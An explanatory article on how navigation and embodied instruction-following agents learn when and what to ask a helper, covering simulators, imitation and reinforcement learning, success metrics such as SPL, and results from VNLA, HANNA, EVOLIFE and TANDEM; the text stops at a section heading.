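# Learning when to ask for help in navigation and embodied instruction-following agents

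## What a help-requesting agent does

A help-requesting agent is a robot, or a program controlling a simulated body, that can ask for assistance while it carries out a task. The task is usually to go somewhere, find something or move household objects, and most of the research uses simulated buildings. The subject grew out of vision-and-language navigation, in which an agent follows instructions in ordinary language using what its camera shows. Early tasks did not let the agent ask questions, but by 2019 researchers had added someone it could ask for help.

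In *Help, Anna!* (2019), Nguyen and Daumé describe one run from start to finish. A person tells the agent to find a mug. The agent starts in a bedroom with no map of the house and senses its surroundings only through a camera. It gets lost near the bathroom and, because a simulated helper is close by, asks for help. The helper replies with a short route description in English, leading to the coffee table in the living room, and a picture of the place where the agent should leave that route. The agent follows the directions until its view matches the picture, then resumes looking for the mug. It gets lost again, asks again, and follows the second answer into the kitchen, where it decides to stop near a mug. The run counts as a success only because a mug is within a set distance of where the agent stopped.

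### What the agent sees and how it moves

At each step the agent receives an observation, here a single colour image from its own point of view, and picks an action. The image shows only a small part of the situation, and the agent does not know its own coordinates or what lies behind the next wall. Researchers therefore model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a formal description of acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden. The agent has to learn a policy, a rule that gives a probability for each possible action $a_t$, given the instruction $I$ and everything the agent has observed so far, $o_{\le t}$. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) writes this policy as $\pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, I)$.

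The house in the mug example is a real building from the Matterport3D simulator, which Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*. The simulator shows the agent photographs of 90 real buildings, taken from 10,800 fixed viewpoints about 2.25 metres apart. The agent can stand only at those viewpoints. To work out which of them connect, the team traced straight lines between them through a 3D model of each building and dropped every link that hit an obstacle or ran longer than 5 metres. They then corrected the remaining links by hand to account for windows and mirrors missing from the model. The result for each building is a navigation graph, with an average of 117 viewpoints and about four links at each. Moving along a link is instant and never fails, so an agent can get lost but can't get stuck on an obstacle.

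Two other simulators appear repeatedly in this literature. Habitat, from Meta, lets the agent move continuously through reconstructed and synthetic interiors. AI2-THOR, from the Allen Institute for AI, offers less realistic synthetic rooms whose objects the agent can handle and change.

### Two policies, a helper and a teacher

The agent in *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018) has six movement actions: turn the camera left, right, up or down by 30 degrees, go forward, and stop. It also has two help actions, request help and do nothing. One neural network, the navigation policy, chooses the next movement, and another, the help-request policy, decides at each step whether to ask. The help-request policy receives the navigation policy's probabilities as an input, so it can respond when no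 single move has a high probability. When the agent asks for help, the answer is added to its original instruction or temporarily replaces it.

Other designs put an ask action in the same list as the movements, so that one policy chooses among all of them. *Ask to Evolve* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, EVOLIFE, which is built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. Its tools include asking a human, walking to a chosen point and searching its memory of places.

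Papers use several words for whoever knows more than the agent (advisor, assistant, oracle, expert), and these words obscure the difference between a helper and a teacher. A helper answers requests while the agent performs its task and remains available during testing. A teacher is a program, used only in training, that has access to the full map and shows the agent the right move or the right moment to ask.

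In the system of Nguyen and colleagues, the teacher and the helper both rely on the same shortest-path calculation, because the helper composes its answer by looking up the teacher's next few moves. The agent learns from the teacher's moves as correct answers, whereas the helper's reply is a sentence such as "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left", which the agent has to interpret and may get wrong.

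### Learning by imitation and by reward

In imitation learning, the agent learns to reproduce the reference action $a^*$ that a teacher names for each situation. Training reduces the loss $-\log \pi(a^* \mid o)$, which is zero when the policy gives the reference action a probability of 1 and grows as that probability shrinks. The agent can learn when to ask for help in the same way, with "request help" or "do nothing" as the reference action. Simulators suit this method well because a program that holds the map can compute the shortest route from wherever the agent is. If the agent always follows the teacher's route during training, an approach known as behaviour cloning, it never practises recovering from a wrong turn. Alternatively, the agent can act on its own choices while the teacher supplies the correct move from wherever it ends up. Anderson and colleagues tried both in their route-following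 experiments, and success in the training buildings was 27.1% with the teacher's steps and 38.6% with the agent's own.

Reinforcement learning needs no reference action. The designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and the agent learns from trials (its own, or records of earlier ones) to choose actions with a high expected total. Later rewards usually count for a little less than immediate ones. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained an exploring robot's requests in this way, from 134 recorded runs in simulated tunnels. A step earned +1 if the robot covered new ground and −1 if it did not. A request that brought a human intervention and then progress earned

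$$1 + \frac{10}{1 + e^{-\Delta \text{area}}},$$

where $\Delta$area is the gain in explored area, which puts the reward somewhere between 6 and 11. An intervention without progress cost 1. If nobody intervened, the robot lost 1 when it got moving by itself, since it had not needed to ask, and gained 1 when it stayed stuck. Nothing in nature fixes these numbers. They express the designer's view of when a request is worth making, and other numbers would produce a robot that asks more or less.

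### Tasks and scores

*Vision-and-Language Navigation*, the survey by Gu, Stefani and colleagues (2022), sorts the field's tasks by what the agent has to achieve. In route following, the instruction describes the path. The standard dataset is Room-to-Room, which was released with the Matterport3D simulator and contains 21,567 instructions averaging 29 words. In object finding, the instruction names only the goal, as in the mug example. Household rearrangement also requires the agent to handle objects, such as opening a drawer to reach a spoon or slicing an apple. ALFRED and TEACh, both set in AI2-THOR, are well-known datasets of such tasks. The survey also sorts tasks by how much the agent may communicate. Some tasks allow no communication, some allow only a signal for help, and others let the agent ask questions in its own words.

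The basic score is the success rate, the share of tasks in which the agent ends at the goal or completes what the person asked. For navigation, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) argued in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* that the agent must itself declare that it has finished, because an agent that merely passes the mug has not shown that it recognised it. Success rates from different tests are not directly comparable, because the tests differ in how close the agent must be when it stops. Room-to-Room allows 3 metres, while one of the object-finding tests that Sheng and colleagues used allows 10 centimetres from an accepted viewing position.

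The same 2018 recommendations introduced success weighted by path length, or SPL, which also takes account of detours:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_N}{N}, \qquad q_i = S_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks and $q_i$ is the score for task $i$. $S_i$ is 1 if that task succeeded and 0 if it failed, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $p_i$ is the distance the agent travelled. If an agent fails one of two tasks and completes the other by walking 20 metres when the shortest path is 10 metres, its success rate is 50% and its SPL is (0 + 10/20)/2, or 0.25.

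*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that SPL ignores the time an agent spends turning on the spot and cannot support comparisons between data sets whose shortest paths differ much in length. *StopWatch* (2026) objects to using the shortest path as the standard, because that presupposes the agent knows where the object is, which no searching agent does. A further problem for help-requesting agents is that the SPL formula has no term for requests, so an agent that asked for directions at every step and followed them perfectly would score 1.

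Papers in this field report nearly every result separately for seen environments, which are buildings used in training, and unseen environments, which are not. The tasks themselves are normally new in both. Success rates are often much lower in unseen buildings. The better of the two Room-to-Room agents above had a success rate of 38.6% in seen buildings and 21.8% in unseen ones. In the mug-finding simulator of Nguyen and Daumé, an agent without help succeeded in 17.2% of tasks in seen buildings and 8.1% in unseen ones. With help, the rates rose to 88.4% and 47.5%, and the agent asked for help 2.9 times per task in seen buildings and 5.8 times in unseen ones.

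Unaided agents have since improved greatly. Wang and colleagues put the best success rate on established route-following tests above 85% in simulated buildings the agents had not seen before. But when the same team ran representative systems on a robot in ten real scenes, one camera-only method succeeded 22% of the time, down from 61% in simulation. A design that separated route planning from motor control succeeded 51% of the time.

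### Why the agent should not ask all the time

Even people do not always reach the goal using written instructions alone. Online workers who followed Room-to-Room instructions in the simulator succeeded 86.4% of the time, and Anderson and colleagues noted that in ordinary life people can also use gestures and dialogue to clear up ambiguity. On 100 Room-to-Room tasks in Habitat, EVOLIFE succeeded 86% of the time without asking questions and 100% of the time when it asked an average of 1.66 questions per task.

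The helper in that experiment was a second copy of the model with access to the goal and the shortest path. Much of the gain came from the agent asking whether it had arrived. In a further analysis, Sheng and colleagues made the agent stop the first time it asked this, and success was 90%. Ten of the fourteen points gained therefore depended on what happened after the question, when the helper could use its access to the goal to confirm the stop or send the agent on.

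If asking for help carries no penalty, the agent has every reason to keep asking. Nguyen and colleagues describe two conflicting goals: the agent should succeed as often as possible and ask as seldom as possible, but more requests generally lead to more success. Because helping takes a person's time, the agent needs either a request budget (a fixed maximum number of requests) or a request cost (a deduction from the reward for each request).

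Asking for help more often does not always lead to more success. In unseen buildings, an agent that Nguyen and Daumé programmed to ask at random made 6.8 requests per task and succeeded 37.1% of the time, so it asked more than their learned policy but succeeded less often. Jiang and colleagues found something similar when twenty people supervised a walking robot through three ten-minute sessions while also checking its object detections. A fixed rule that raised an alert whenever the robot slowed down or stopped finding new ground produced 17.0 alerts per session, and a learned policy produced 10.7. The robot explored more with the learned policy (678 square metres against 596), and participants rated their workload lower. They rated it highest in the sessions with no alerts, which left them to keep watching the robot.

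### Lost, or unsure what the person meant

An agent may ask for help because it is lost or unable to continue, or because it does not know what the person meant. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests whether robots query or decline faulty instructions, gives a clear example of unclear meaning, in which the robot is told to move the bottle next to the plate when two similar bottles are in view. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) distinguishes such ambiguity from uncertainty, which is incomplete knowledge, as when the toy car the robot should pick up is out of its view. It criticises a number of earlier studies for treating missing information as ambiguity. The distinction is not always sharp, since *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) draws a similar one, between the limits of what a robot can sense and its failures to interpret what a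 person said, and places false presuppositions in both categories.

The distinction still matters because it determines who can help. Anyone who knows the building can direct a lost agent to the kitchen, and with enough time the agent might find it alone. But the agent cannot learn by exploring which of two bottles a person meant, so it needs help from the person who gave the instruction or someone who knows what that person wants.

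Many experiments cover only one of the two reasons for asking, being lost or having unclear instructions. In the mug-finding task, any mug will do and the simulator guarantees that there is one, so the results concern lost agents and provide little evidence about unclear instructions. Sheng and colleagues tested both with EVOLIFE. It asked 2.83 and 3.21 questions per task on two benchmarks where it at first knew only the object's category and the helper knew which particular object was the target, compared with 1.66 when following routes. On a physical robot, it also needed help beyond a description. It returned to a room it had left earlier, found the door closed, and asked a person nearby to open it.

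## Kinds of help and how the agent uses them

The table below orders the kinds of help that researchers have tested by how much the agent still has to do. Most fall somewhere between opening a door for a robot, which then only has to carry on, and answering "no" when it asks whether it has arrived, which leaves it with nearly all of the work.

| Help | Example | What remains for the agent |
|---|---|---|
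| Takeover | An expert steers the agent for a few steps | Nothing, until the expert hands back control |
| Next correct action | "Go forward" | Make one move |
| Short subgoal in words | "Turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left" | Turn a phrase into a few moves |
| Route description with a picture | Directions to the coffee table and a photograph of the spot | Match landmarks to the camera view and recognise where to stop |
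| Description of the current place or the goal | "The mug is in the kitchen, near the sink" | Find the whole route |
| Yes or no | "No, not that one" | Work out what to do instead |

The kinds of help are ordered by effort rather than usefulness. A well-timed "yes" can be all an agent needs to complete a task, and an exact route is of little use to an agent that cannot follow it.

### Takeover compared with advice

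Nguyen and colleagues divide help into direct and indirect interventions. In a direct intervention, the helper takes over and its decisions overwrite the agent's, so the agent always does what the helper intended. In an indirect intervention, the helper only adds information and the agent still picks its own moves. With a self-driving car, taking the steering wheel is direct and telling the car to stop is indirect. Only indirect interventions can cause what they call intervention interpretation error, the difference between what the helper meant and what the agent took it to mean.

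In Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance (VNLA), an object-finding task, the helper composes advice by a fixed recipe. When the agent asks for help, the helper looks up the next four moves on the shortest route, for example right, right, forward, left. It replaces each move with a set phrase, merges repeated turns and repeated steps, and joins the results with commas. If each right turn is 30 degrees, the advice in this example is "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left". The merging is meant to make the wording a little harder to interpret than a plain list of moves.

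The program then puts the answer in front of the original request, so the agent reads the directions followed by "find a towel in the kitchen". The directions stay there until the agent next asks for help, so the agent also has to learn that they no longer apply once it has carried them out.

To measure how much the success rate drops when the agent has to interpret advice, the team compared three arrangements. In unseen buildings, the agent succeeded in 34.50% of tasks when it read the helper's phrases and moved by itself, 34.56% when it received the same phrases but the helper also made the moves for it, and 32.19% when the helper made the moves and gave no phrases. An agent that never asked for help succeeded in 6.36%.

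Having to interpret the advice thus barely reduced the agent's performance. Takeover without words did worst, even though takeover can't be misunderstood. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the phrases are useful as extra input even when the agent does not need them as orders. The difference is small, though, and the agents trained for different lengths of time. The team compared them at similar success rates on a separate set of tasks in seen buildings, which took 70,000 training rounds without phrases and 100,000 with them.

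The near tie between advice and takeover also owes a lot to how simple the advice was. With four moves and half a dozen set phrases, there was little to misread. Nguyen and Daumé described this kind of help as primitive and highly scripted when they introduced their own simulator.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask When It Pays*, observe that the helper in early interactive navigation often returned the best next action or a paraphrase of part of the route. One of their examples is *Just Ask*, in which Chi, Eric and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to question a user when it was confused. This raised the success rate by at least 15% with an average of one question per task.

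### Directions from helpers who know only some routes

The VNLA helper is always present and knows the whole map. Neither is true in HANNA, the simulator behind the mug example. Nguyen and Daumé scattered helpers through each building, and the agent can ask one only when it comes within 2 metres. Each helper is a set of routes that begin at the same place. When the agent asks for help, the helper picks the route that passes closest to a goal, and its picture shows the point where the agent should leave that route. When the agent leaves the route, correctly or not, it receives a second picture showing a location where it can find the object.

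The paper compares this to travelling by subway, where passengers ride part of an existing line and then change or walk. The directions are Room-to-Room instructions, which people wrote for a different purpose, so they are far more varied than the VNLA phrases. They also describe the entire route even if the agent should leave it halfway, so the picture matters.

Nguyen and Daumé proved that helpers can cover a whole building with relatively few written routes if the agent can string several together. Their construction picks one location as the root and arranges the others as a tree below it. For every location, it collects directions to the places 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps closer to the root, and directions back again. The agent can then make any trip by going up the tree to a shared ancestor and down the other side, using a number of instructions proportional to $\log N$, where $N$ is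 the number of locations. The collection contains at most $2N\log_2 N$ instructions, while connecting every pair of locations directly takes on the order of $N^2$. For a building with 125 locations, the average in HANNA, the limit is about 1,740 instructions, compared with 15,500 for direct connections.

The proof assumes that the agent follows every instruction perfectly. If it does not, each extra instruction in the chain is another chance to get lost. HANNA used the existing Room-to-Room routes, an average of 211 per building, instead of this construction.

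The experiments tested how well the agent used what the helpers gave it. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Help received | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.21 | 8.10 |
| Pictures only | 84.95 | 31.88 |
| Pictures and written directions | 88.37 | 47.45 |
| Pictures and written directions, followed perfectly | 90.99 | 83.56 |

In seen buildings, the written directions added only 3.4 percentage points over pictures alone, because the agent had trained there and could recognise the place in the picture. In unseen buildings, they added more than 15 points.

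The last row comes from an agent that used the teacher's moves whenever it was following a helper's directions, but otherwise had to find its own way and decide when to ask. In unseen buildings it succeeded in 83.56% of tasks and made 3.2 requests per task. The agent that had to interpret the directions itself completed fewer than half of its tasks and made 5.8 requests per task. The helpers' patchy knowledge was therefore not the main obstacle, since their directions were good enough for the first agent to complete most tasks.

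Nguyen and Daumé later corrected a technical flaw in these figures. The program ran tasks in batches, and one agent's switch to a new instruction could reset part of the other agents' memory. When they reran the unseen tests one task at a time, the pattern was the same, with success rates of 29.91% with pictures only, 45.43% with pictures and directions, and 79.01% with perfect following. They recommend that other researchers compare against these corrected numbers.

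### Asking about the place, the goal or a nearer target

In VNLA and HANNA, the agent can only signal that it wants help, and the helper decides what to provide. *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, 2021) lets the agent choose between asking for a better description of where it is, a better description of the goal, or a subgoal.

In their example, a robot looking for a newly bought rice cooker asks about the goal and learns that the cooker is in the kitchen, next to a sink. Later, when it can't recognise its surroundings, it asks where it is and learns that it is in the living room, next to a couch. If the trip is still too hard, it asks for a subgoal, and the helper tells it to find the statue in the hallway.

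The authors chose this menu instead of imitating the questions people ask because people and robots need help with different things. A person rarely needs to ask what objects are nearby, but the answer might greatly help a robot with poor vision.

The agent keeps its targets on a stack, a list in which only the top entry is active. At first the stack holds just the main goal. Each subgoal goes on top, and the agent pursues it until it decides it has finished, then removes it and returns to the entry below. The task ends when the agent removes the main goal. A request about the goal replaces the top entry's description with a fuller one instead of adding a new entry.

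The simulated helper places a subgoal about halfway along the shortest path $p$ from the agent to its current target, with a limit of three locations ahead:

$$k = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{|p|}{2} \right\rfloor, 3\right)$$

Here $k$ is the subgoal's position on the path. If the subgoal is next to the agent, the helper names the next move. The same request can therefore bring two kinds of help, depending on how far the subgoal is from the agent.

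The task is stricter than the HANNA task. A person asks for an object in a type of room, such as a mug in a kitchen, and has one particular location in mind. The agent succeeds only if it stops exactly there, even if other locations fit the request. It moves through Matterport3D buildings, but instead of the photographs other agents receive, it gets lists of features that name rooms and objects and give each object's distance and direction. The agent therefore does not have to recognise objects, but it also lacks information about colours, shapes and other things a photograph would show.

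The experiment has three phases, which imitate a robot that learns in a simulator and then moves to a real house where it sees less well:

1. In pre-training, the agent learns to navigate in 36 buildings with rich descriptions. Each can include the name of the room and up to 20 nearby objects.
2. In training, the descriptions become sparse. They omit the name of the room the agent is in and every object outside the 100 most common types, out of roughly 1,000. The navigation policy no longer changes. The agent now learns by reinforcement learning when to ask and what to ask for, and a request about the place or the goal brings back the rich description. Each request or move carries a small cost, and stopping far from the goal carries a larger one. This phase uses the original buildings and 18 new ones.
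3. In evaluation, the agent faces three types of test: a familiar building with a new starting room, a familiar building with a new type of object, and an unseen building.

### Which request helps where

Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé also tested agents that followed fixed rules instead of learning what to request. Their results show what each kind of information contributes. The figures are again success rates in percent.

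| Help | New starting room | New object type | Unseen building |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 16.4 | 3.0 |
| Goal described once | 67.2 | 56.6 | 9.7 |
| Current place described at every step | 77.9 | 30.6 | 4.1 |
| Both descriptions | 97.8 | 81.7 | 9.4 |
| Learned requests, including subgoals | 85.8 | 78.2 | 19.8 |
| Learned requests, subgoals followed perfectly | 94.3 | 95.1 | 92.6 |

In a familiar building, describing the agent's current place raised success from 43.4% to 77.9%, since an agent that knows where it is can often work out how to reach its goal. When the object was of a new type, describing the goal helped more. In an unseen building, describing the current place barely helped, likely because knowing you are in the living room does not tell you where the kitchen is in a house you have never seen.

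Being able to request subgoals helped the agent in unseen buildings, where it succeeded in 19.8% of tasks, about twice the rate of the agent that received both descriptions throughout. In familiar buildings it did worse than that agent, most clearly when starting from a new room (85.8% against 97.8%). Averaged over all three tests, it made about five requests per task, compared with twelve for the agent with both descriptions.

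The policy also seems to have learned when each request is useful. On the validation tasks, it asked about the goal at most once, in the first step. It asked about its current location less often as the task went on, and it made most of its subgoal requests in the middle, after trying and failing to reach the goal. It requested about 3.5 times as many subgoals in unseen buildings as in familiar ones with new objects.

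To test whether this timing mattered, the team built a rule-based agent that asked about the goal first, then made the same average number of each request as the learned policy, but at random moments. It succeeded in 12.7% of tasks in unseen buildings, 7.1 percentage points below the learned policy.

### Subgoals of subgoals

In those tests the stack had room for the main goal and one subgoal. Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé also tried a stack of three, which let the agent ask for an easier target on the way to a subgoal it was struggling to reach. The agent succeeded on 12.5% of the validation tasks in unseen buildings without subgoals, 21.6% with one level of subgoals and 33.5% with two.

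Part of the gain probably comes from two levels of subgoals making the help more like step-by-step instructions. A subgoal is at most three locations away, so a subgoal of a subgoal is even closer, and the helper names the next move whenever the target is adjacent.

The second level of subgoals also had drawbacks. The agent requested an average of 5.0 subgoals per task, up from 1.7, and its total number of requests rose from about five to about seven. It asked less often where it was, which reduced its success in tests that depended on that information. When it started from a new room in a familiar building, its success rate fell from 92.2% without subgoals to 86.9% with one level and 83.2% with two. With new types of object, it requested 4.5 subgoals, up from 1.0, with practically no improvement.

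The authors attribute this to a weakness in training. The part of the system that estimates how well a task will go was too optimistic about situations in which the agent requests a subgoal, so the agent learned to request more subgoals than it needed. A more detailed set of help options therefore isn't automatically better, because the agent also has to learn when not to use each one.

### Yes-or-no questions and their answers

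Even a yes or no can have a large effect when the agent must stop in exactly the right place. Sheng and colleagues also ran other benchmarks in which they made EVOLIFE stop the first time it asked whether it had arrived. Success fell from 100% to 69% on a benchmark where the agent must find an object of a named type and stop within 25 centimetres of an accepted viewing position. It fell only from 100% to 95% on a second route-following benchmark, where stopping within 3 metres is enough.

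The yes or no accounts for only part of that effect, because the simulated helper answers in ordinary sentences and often adds directions. In one run, the agent asked whether a wooden door was its destination or whether it should continue through a narrow archway. The helper said the door was not the destination and added that the target was beyond the archway, at the end of a hallway lined with pictures.

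In *Good Time to Ask*, a learning framework by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), the agent asks whether the target object is in view, and the feedback marks where the object appears in the camera image. With only a "yes", the agent would still have to work out which visible object is the target.

Zhao and colleagues kept the kinds of answer apart. Their agent, TANDEM, has to find one particular object among similar ones, and it can ask four types of question:

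- An appearance question brings a description of the object, with no mention of its room or the route.
- A region question brings the room or area, with nothing about what the object looks like.
- A route question brings a hint about which way to go, without coordinates, distances or an exact list of moves.
- A confirmation question brings a "yes" only if the object in question is the target, is visible in front of the agent and is within 3 metres.

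The team also estimated how informative each type of answer is. They had a language model label the details that reduce uncertainty in several collections of human-written navigation texts, then converted the labels into weights. Route answers had the highest weight (0.240), followed by appearance (0.182), region (0.162) and confirmation (0.103). The method is rough because the weights depend on one model's judgement, but the order broadly matches the one in the table at the start of this section.

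TANDEM stopped within 1.5 metres of the right object in 35.3% of tasks when it could ask questions and in 20.0% when it could not, even though the version without questions received a full description of the target at the start. It asked an average of 3.57 questions per task. Appearance and region questions came mostly in the first 30% to 40% of a task, and confirmation questions peaked near the end. Route questions came at any point, typically in long corridors, at junctions and at dead ends. About two thirds of the route questions were about where the goal room was, and only a tenth were explicit requests for a route.

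The type of question an agent needed also changed with the task's difficulty. TANDEM asked for confirmation 0.05 times on average on easy tasks and 2.60 times on hard ones, which had more similar objects to rule out.

Zhao and colleagues provide some further evidence that route answers matter most. They tested four older agents, first letting them ask freely and then requiring them to weigh whether each question was worth asking. Three of the agents cut their questions from between eight and nine per task to a little over three but kept asking about routes, and their success rates changed by less than a percentage point. The fourth, COIN, stopped asking about routes, and its success rate fell from 18.6% to 13.0%. COIN cut its other questions by a smaller share than the other agents did, so the missing route answers are the most likely reason for the drop.

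### Help the agent can interpret

Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé let the helper send anything the navigation policy accepts as input, reasoning that "only information interpretable by the agent is useful". Researchers can expand what the policy accepts by training it on new kinds of description or changing its architecture, but until they do, a more knowledgeable helper makes little difference.

Comparisons with perfect following show how much success agents can lose when they fail to follow the help they receive. In VNLA, where advice came in short set phrases, the agent lost almost nothing by having to interpret it. In HANNA, where people wrote the directions, success in unseen buildings was 36 percentage points lower than with perfect following. In the study with three kinds of request, the difference was 73 points (19.8% against 92.6%).

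Some of the difference in that last comparison comes from how often the agents asked for help. The agent that always reached its subgoals learned its own request policy and asked for 6.3 subgoals per task, whereas the ordinary agent asked for 1.7. Asking more often is sensible once subgoals reliably work. The ordinary agent had trouble understanding the helper, but it also frequently failed to complete the short trips to its subgoals, which it had to make through an unfamiliar building with sparse information.

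Recent language models have changed this considerably, at least in simulation. The helper in the EVOLIFE experiments gives directions as a person might, using landmarks and phrases such as "to your left". Sheng and colleagues ran the same 100 route-following tasks with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a much cheaper model than GPT-6 Astra. Its success rate rose from 55% without questions to 98% with an average of 3.21 questions per task, while GPT-6 Astra's rose by 14 points. DeepSeek was the weaker navigator and needed about twice as many questions, but it had little trouble using the answers.

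The helper was again a copy of the navigator's own model, which may have made its answers easier to interpret than another helper's. In every remaining failure across the team's benchmarks, the agent had identified the right target but stopped too far away. In one case, the helper confirmed which bookcase the person meant, and the agent went to it but stopped 73 centimetres from the reference position, when the benchmark allowed 25.

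## Learning to ask by imitating a teacher that knows the map

An agent that can follow directions still has to choose when to ask for them. In VNLA and HANNA, it learned this by imitating a teacher with the full map. The teacher can find the right movement by taking the next step on the shortest path, but there is no equally simple way to calculate when to ask, so both simulators use hand-written rules for requests.

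### Why the best moment is hard to compute

Whether a request is worth making depends on what the agent would do without it. An agent that is supposed to enter the kitchen needs help at a doorway only if it is about to go somewhere else, such as the bathroom. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the best time to ask takes a lot of computation to find, even with perfect information about the building and the agent. It depends on the agent's internal state, a long list of numbers inside a neural network, and on its navigation policy, which keeps changing during training, so a request that was necessary early on may be unnecessary later.

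Requests also affect everything that comes after them. The team calls its general framework imitation learning with indirect intervention, because it extends imitation learning to agents that can still get advice in testing. The aim is to find the navigation policy and the help-request policy that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_{\text{agent}}}\left[\mathcal{L}(s, \pi_{\text{nav}}, \pi_{\text{ask}})\right]$$

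$\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the two policies differ from their teachers in situation $s$, and $p_{\text{agent}}$ describes how often the agent reaches each situation through its own choices. Both policies affect $p_{\text{agent}}$. If the agent asks at different moments, it walks to different places and then faces different decisions about whether to ask.

### The five rules in VNLA

Nguyen and colleagues therefore gave up on the optimal moment and wrote a teacher that recommends a request whenever one of five conditions holds.

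| The teacher recommends a request when | Setting used | Needs the map and goal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has strayed from the shortest path | More than 8 metres | Yes |
| The agent is "confused", with no clear favourite among its moves | Entropy within 1.0 of its maximum | No |
| The agent has stayed at one viewpoint | The last 9 steps | No |
| The agent has at least as many requests left as steps | | No |
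| The agent is at the goal but its most likely move is to go forward | | Yes |

The confusion rule uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible actions:

$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

Entropy is highest when all six movement actions are equally likely, where it equals $\log 6$, or about 1.79 with natural logarithms. The agent counts as confused when $\log 6 - H(p) < 1.0$. An agent split evenly between two moves has an entropy of 0.69, which is 1.10 below the maximum, so it does not count as confused. If it is split evenly between three moves, the difference falls to 0.69 and the teacher recommends asking.

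The rule about leftover requests exists because the agent has a fixed budget of roughly one request per ten allowed steps, and an unused request is useless once the task ends.

### Two passes at every step

The agent has to decide whether to ask before it moves, but it also has to take the answer into account when it moves. The program handles this by running the navigation policy twice per step:

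1. The navigation policy reads the camera image and the current instruction and gives each move a tentative probability.
2. The help-request policy receives those probabilities, the image, the navigation policy's internal state and the number of requests left. It outputs a probability of asking.
3. If the agent asks, the helper's directions go in front of the instruction.
4. The navigation policy runs again, now with the updated instruction and the information that the agent has or has not just asked. The agent moves according to this second set of probabilities.

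During training, the teacher's rules determine whether the agent asks for help in the third step, and the help-request policy only learns to predict their output. Its errors do not feed back into the navigation policy. Preliminary experiments that allowed this feedback gave worse results.

### Who steers after a request

The helper's advice can conflict with the teacher's route. Suppose the helper says "turn left, go forward" and the agent turns right by mistake. The teacher's shortest path from the new position may no longer match the directions, which are still part of the agent's instruction. Training the agent to follow the directions would then teach it wrong moves, but training it to follow the teacher's new route may teach it to ignore the helper, making its requests useless in testing.

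Nguyen and colleagues avoid the conflict with what they call behaviour cloning under interventions. The teacher steers for the four steps that a piece of advice covers. The agent still learns to predict each move, but it can't leave the described path, so the advice always matches the correct moves. The rest of the time, the agent chooses its own moves.

The drawback is a gap between training and testing. In testing, the helper doesn't make the agent's moves, so an agent that misreads the second of four moves ends up in a situation it has never practised. The team acknowledged this weakness of behaviour cloning and left it for future work. It probably mattered little in VNLA, where the agent did as well carrying out the advice alone as when the helper made the moves for it.

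The gap is more serious when directions are longer and more natural. In *DialNav*, Han, Min and colleagues (2025) introduced a task in which the agent questions a remote guide who knows the building but cannot see where the agent is. They collected conversations between pairs of people for training. A recorded answer is valid only where the person asked the question, so an agent that trains on a whole conversation has to stay on the recorded path and so never learns to recover from its own errors.

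Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation*, dealt with this by training on both kinds of run. In one, the agent follows the recorded path and receives each answer at the right place. The other branches off at each question, and the agent then moves by its own policy without further answers while a teacher gives the next step of the shortest path from the agent's current position.

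When the team left out the branches, success in seen buildings stayed at 58.24%, but in unseen buildings it fell from 29.05% to 21.16%. Almost all of the loss was in successful runs where the agent walked at least 1.3 times the shortest distance, which fell from 17.85% of all tasks to 10.37%. The unseen set has fewer than 300 tasks, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but a loss concentrated on longer routes is what one would expect if the agent had never learned to get back on course.

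### What the VNLA teacher achieved

The team compared five ways of deciding when to ask. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Help-request policy | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.39 | 6.36 |
| Ask at every step from the start until the budget runs out | 40.33 | 20.00 |
| Ask at random steps | 42.98 | 25.05 |
| Learned | 52.09 | 34.50 |
| Follow the teacher's rules directly | 52.26 | 34.95 |

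Asking at the start does worst among the policies that ask for help, probably partly because the answers overlap. Each answer covers the next four moves, so three requests on consecutive steps cover only six moves, while three requests spread over the task can cover twelve.

The learned policy beat random asking by more than nine percentage points in both kinds of building. However, each agent was trained with the same help-request policy it was tested with, so the agents also learned to navigate under different conditions. The table therefore does not isolate the effect of good timing.

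The learned policy was within half a point of the teacher, so the network had little trouble copying the rules. That is partly due to how Nguyen and colleagues chose the rules. They note that other settings would give a teacher that succeeds more often but is harder to imitate.

The team also trained agents with only some of the five rules to see which ones the agent needed. With the three rules that need no map (confusion, standing still and leftover requests), success in unseen buildings was 35.52%, about one percentage point higher than with all five. With only the two rules that need the map, it was between 5.64% and 8.78%, depending on how far the agent could stray before the teacher recommended a request. An agent that never asks reaches 6.36%.

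So in the experiment that introduced this method, the teacher's knowledge of the map contributed nothing measurable to the decision to ask. The three useful rules depend only on the agent's own probabilities, its recent moves and two counters, so the agent could apply them directly during testing without learning a help-request policy.

Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for why the map rules failed. The set of buildings was small, and by the end of training the agent had memorised its tasks so well that it rarely strayed. The teacher then had almost no mistakes to label, so the agent learned that the answer is nearly always "do nothing". They kept the map rules to show that a policy can learn from conditions it cannot check itself, and they expected them to be more useful in larger sets of buildings.

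### HANNA's teacher waits for the end

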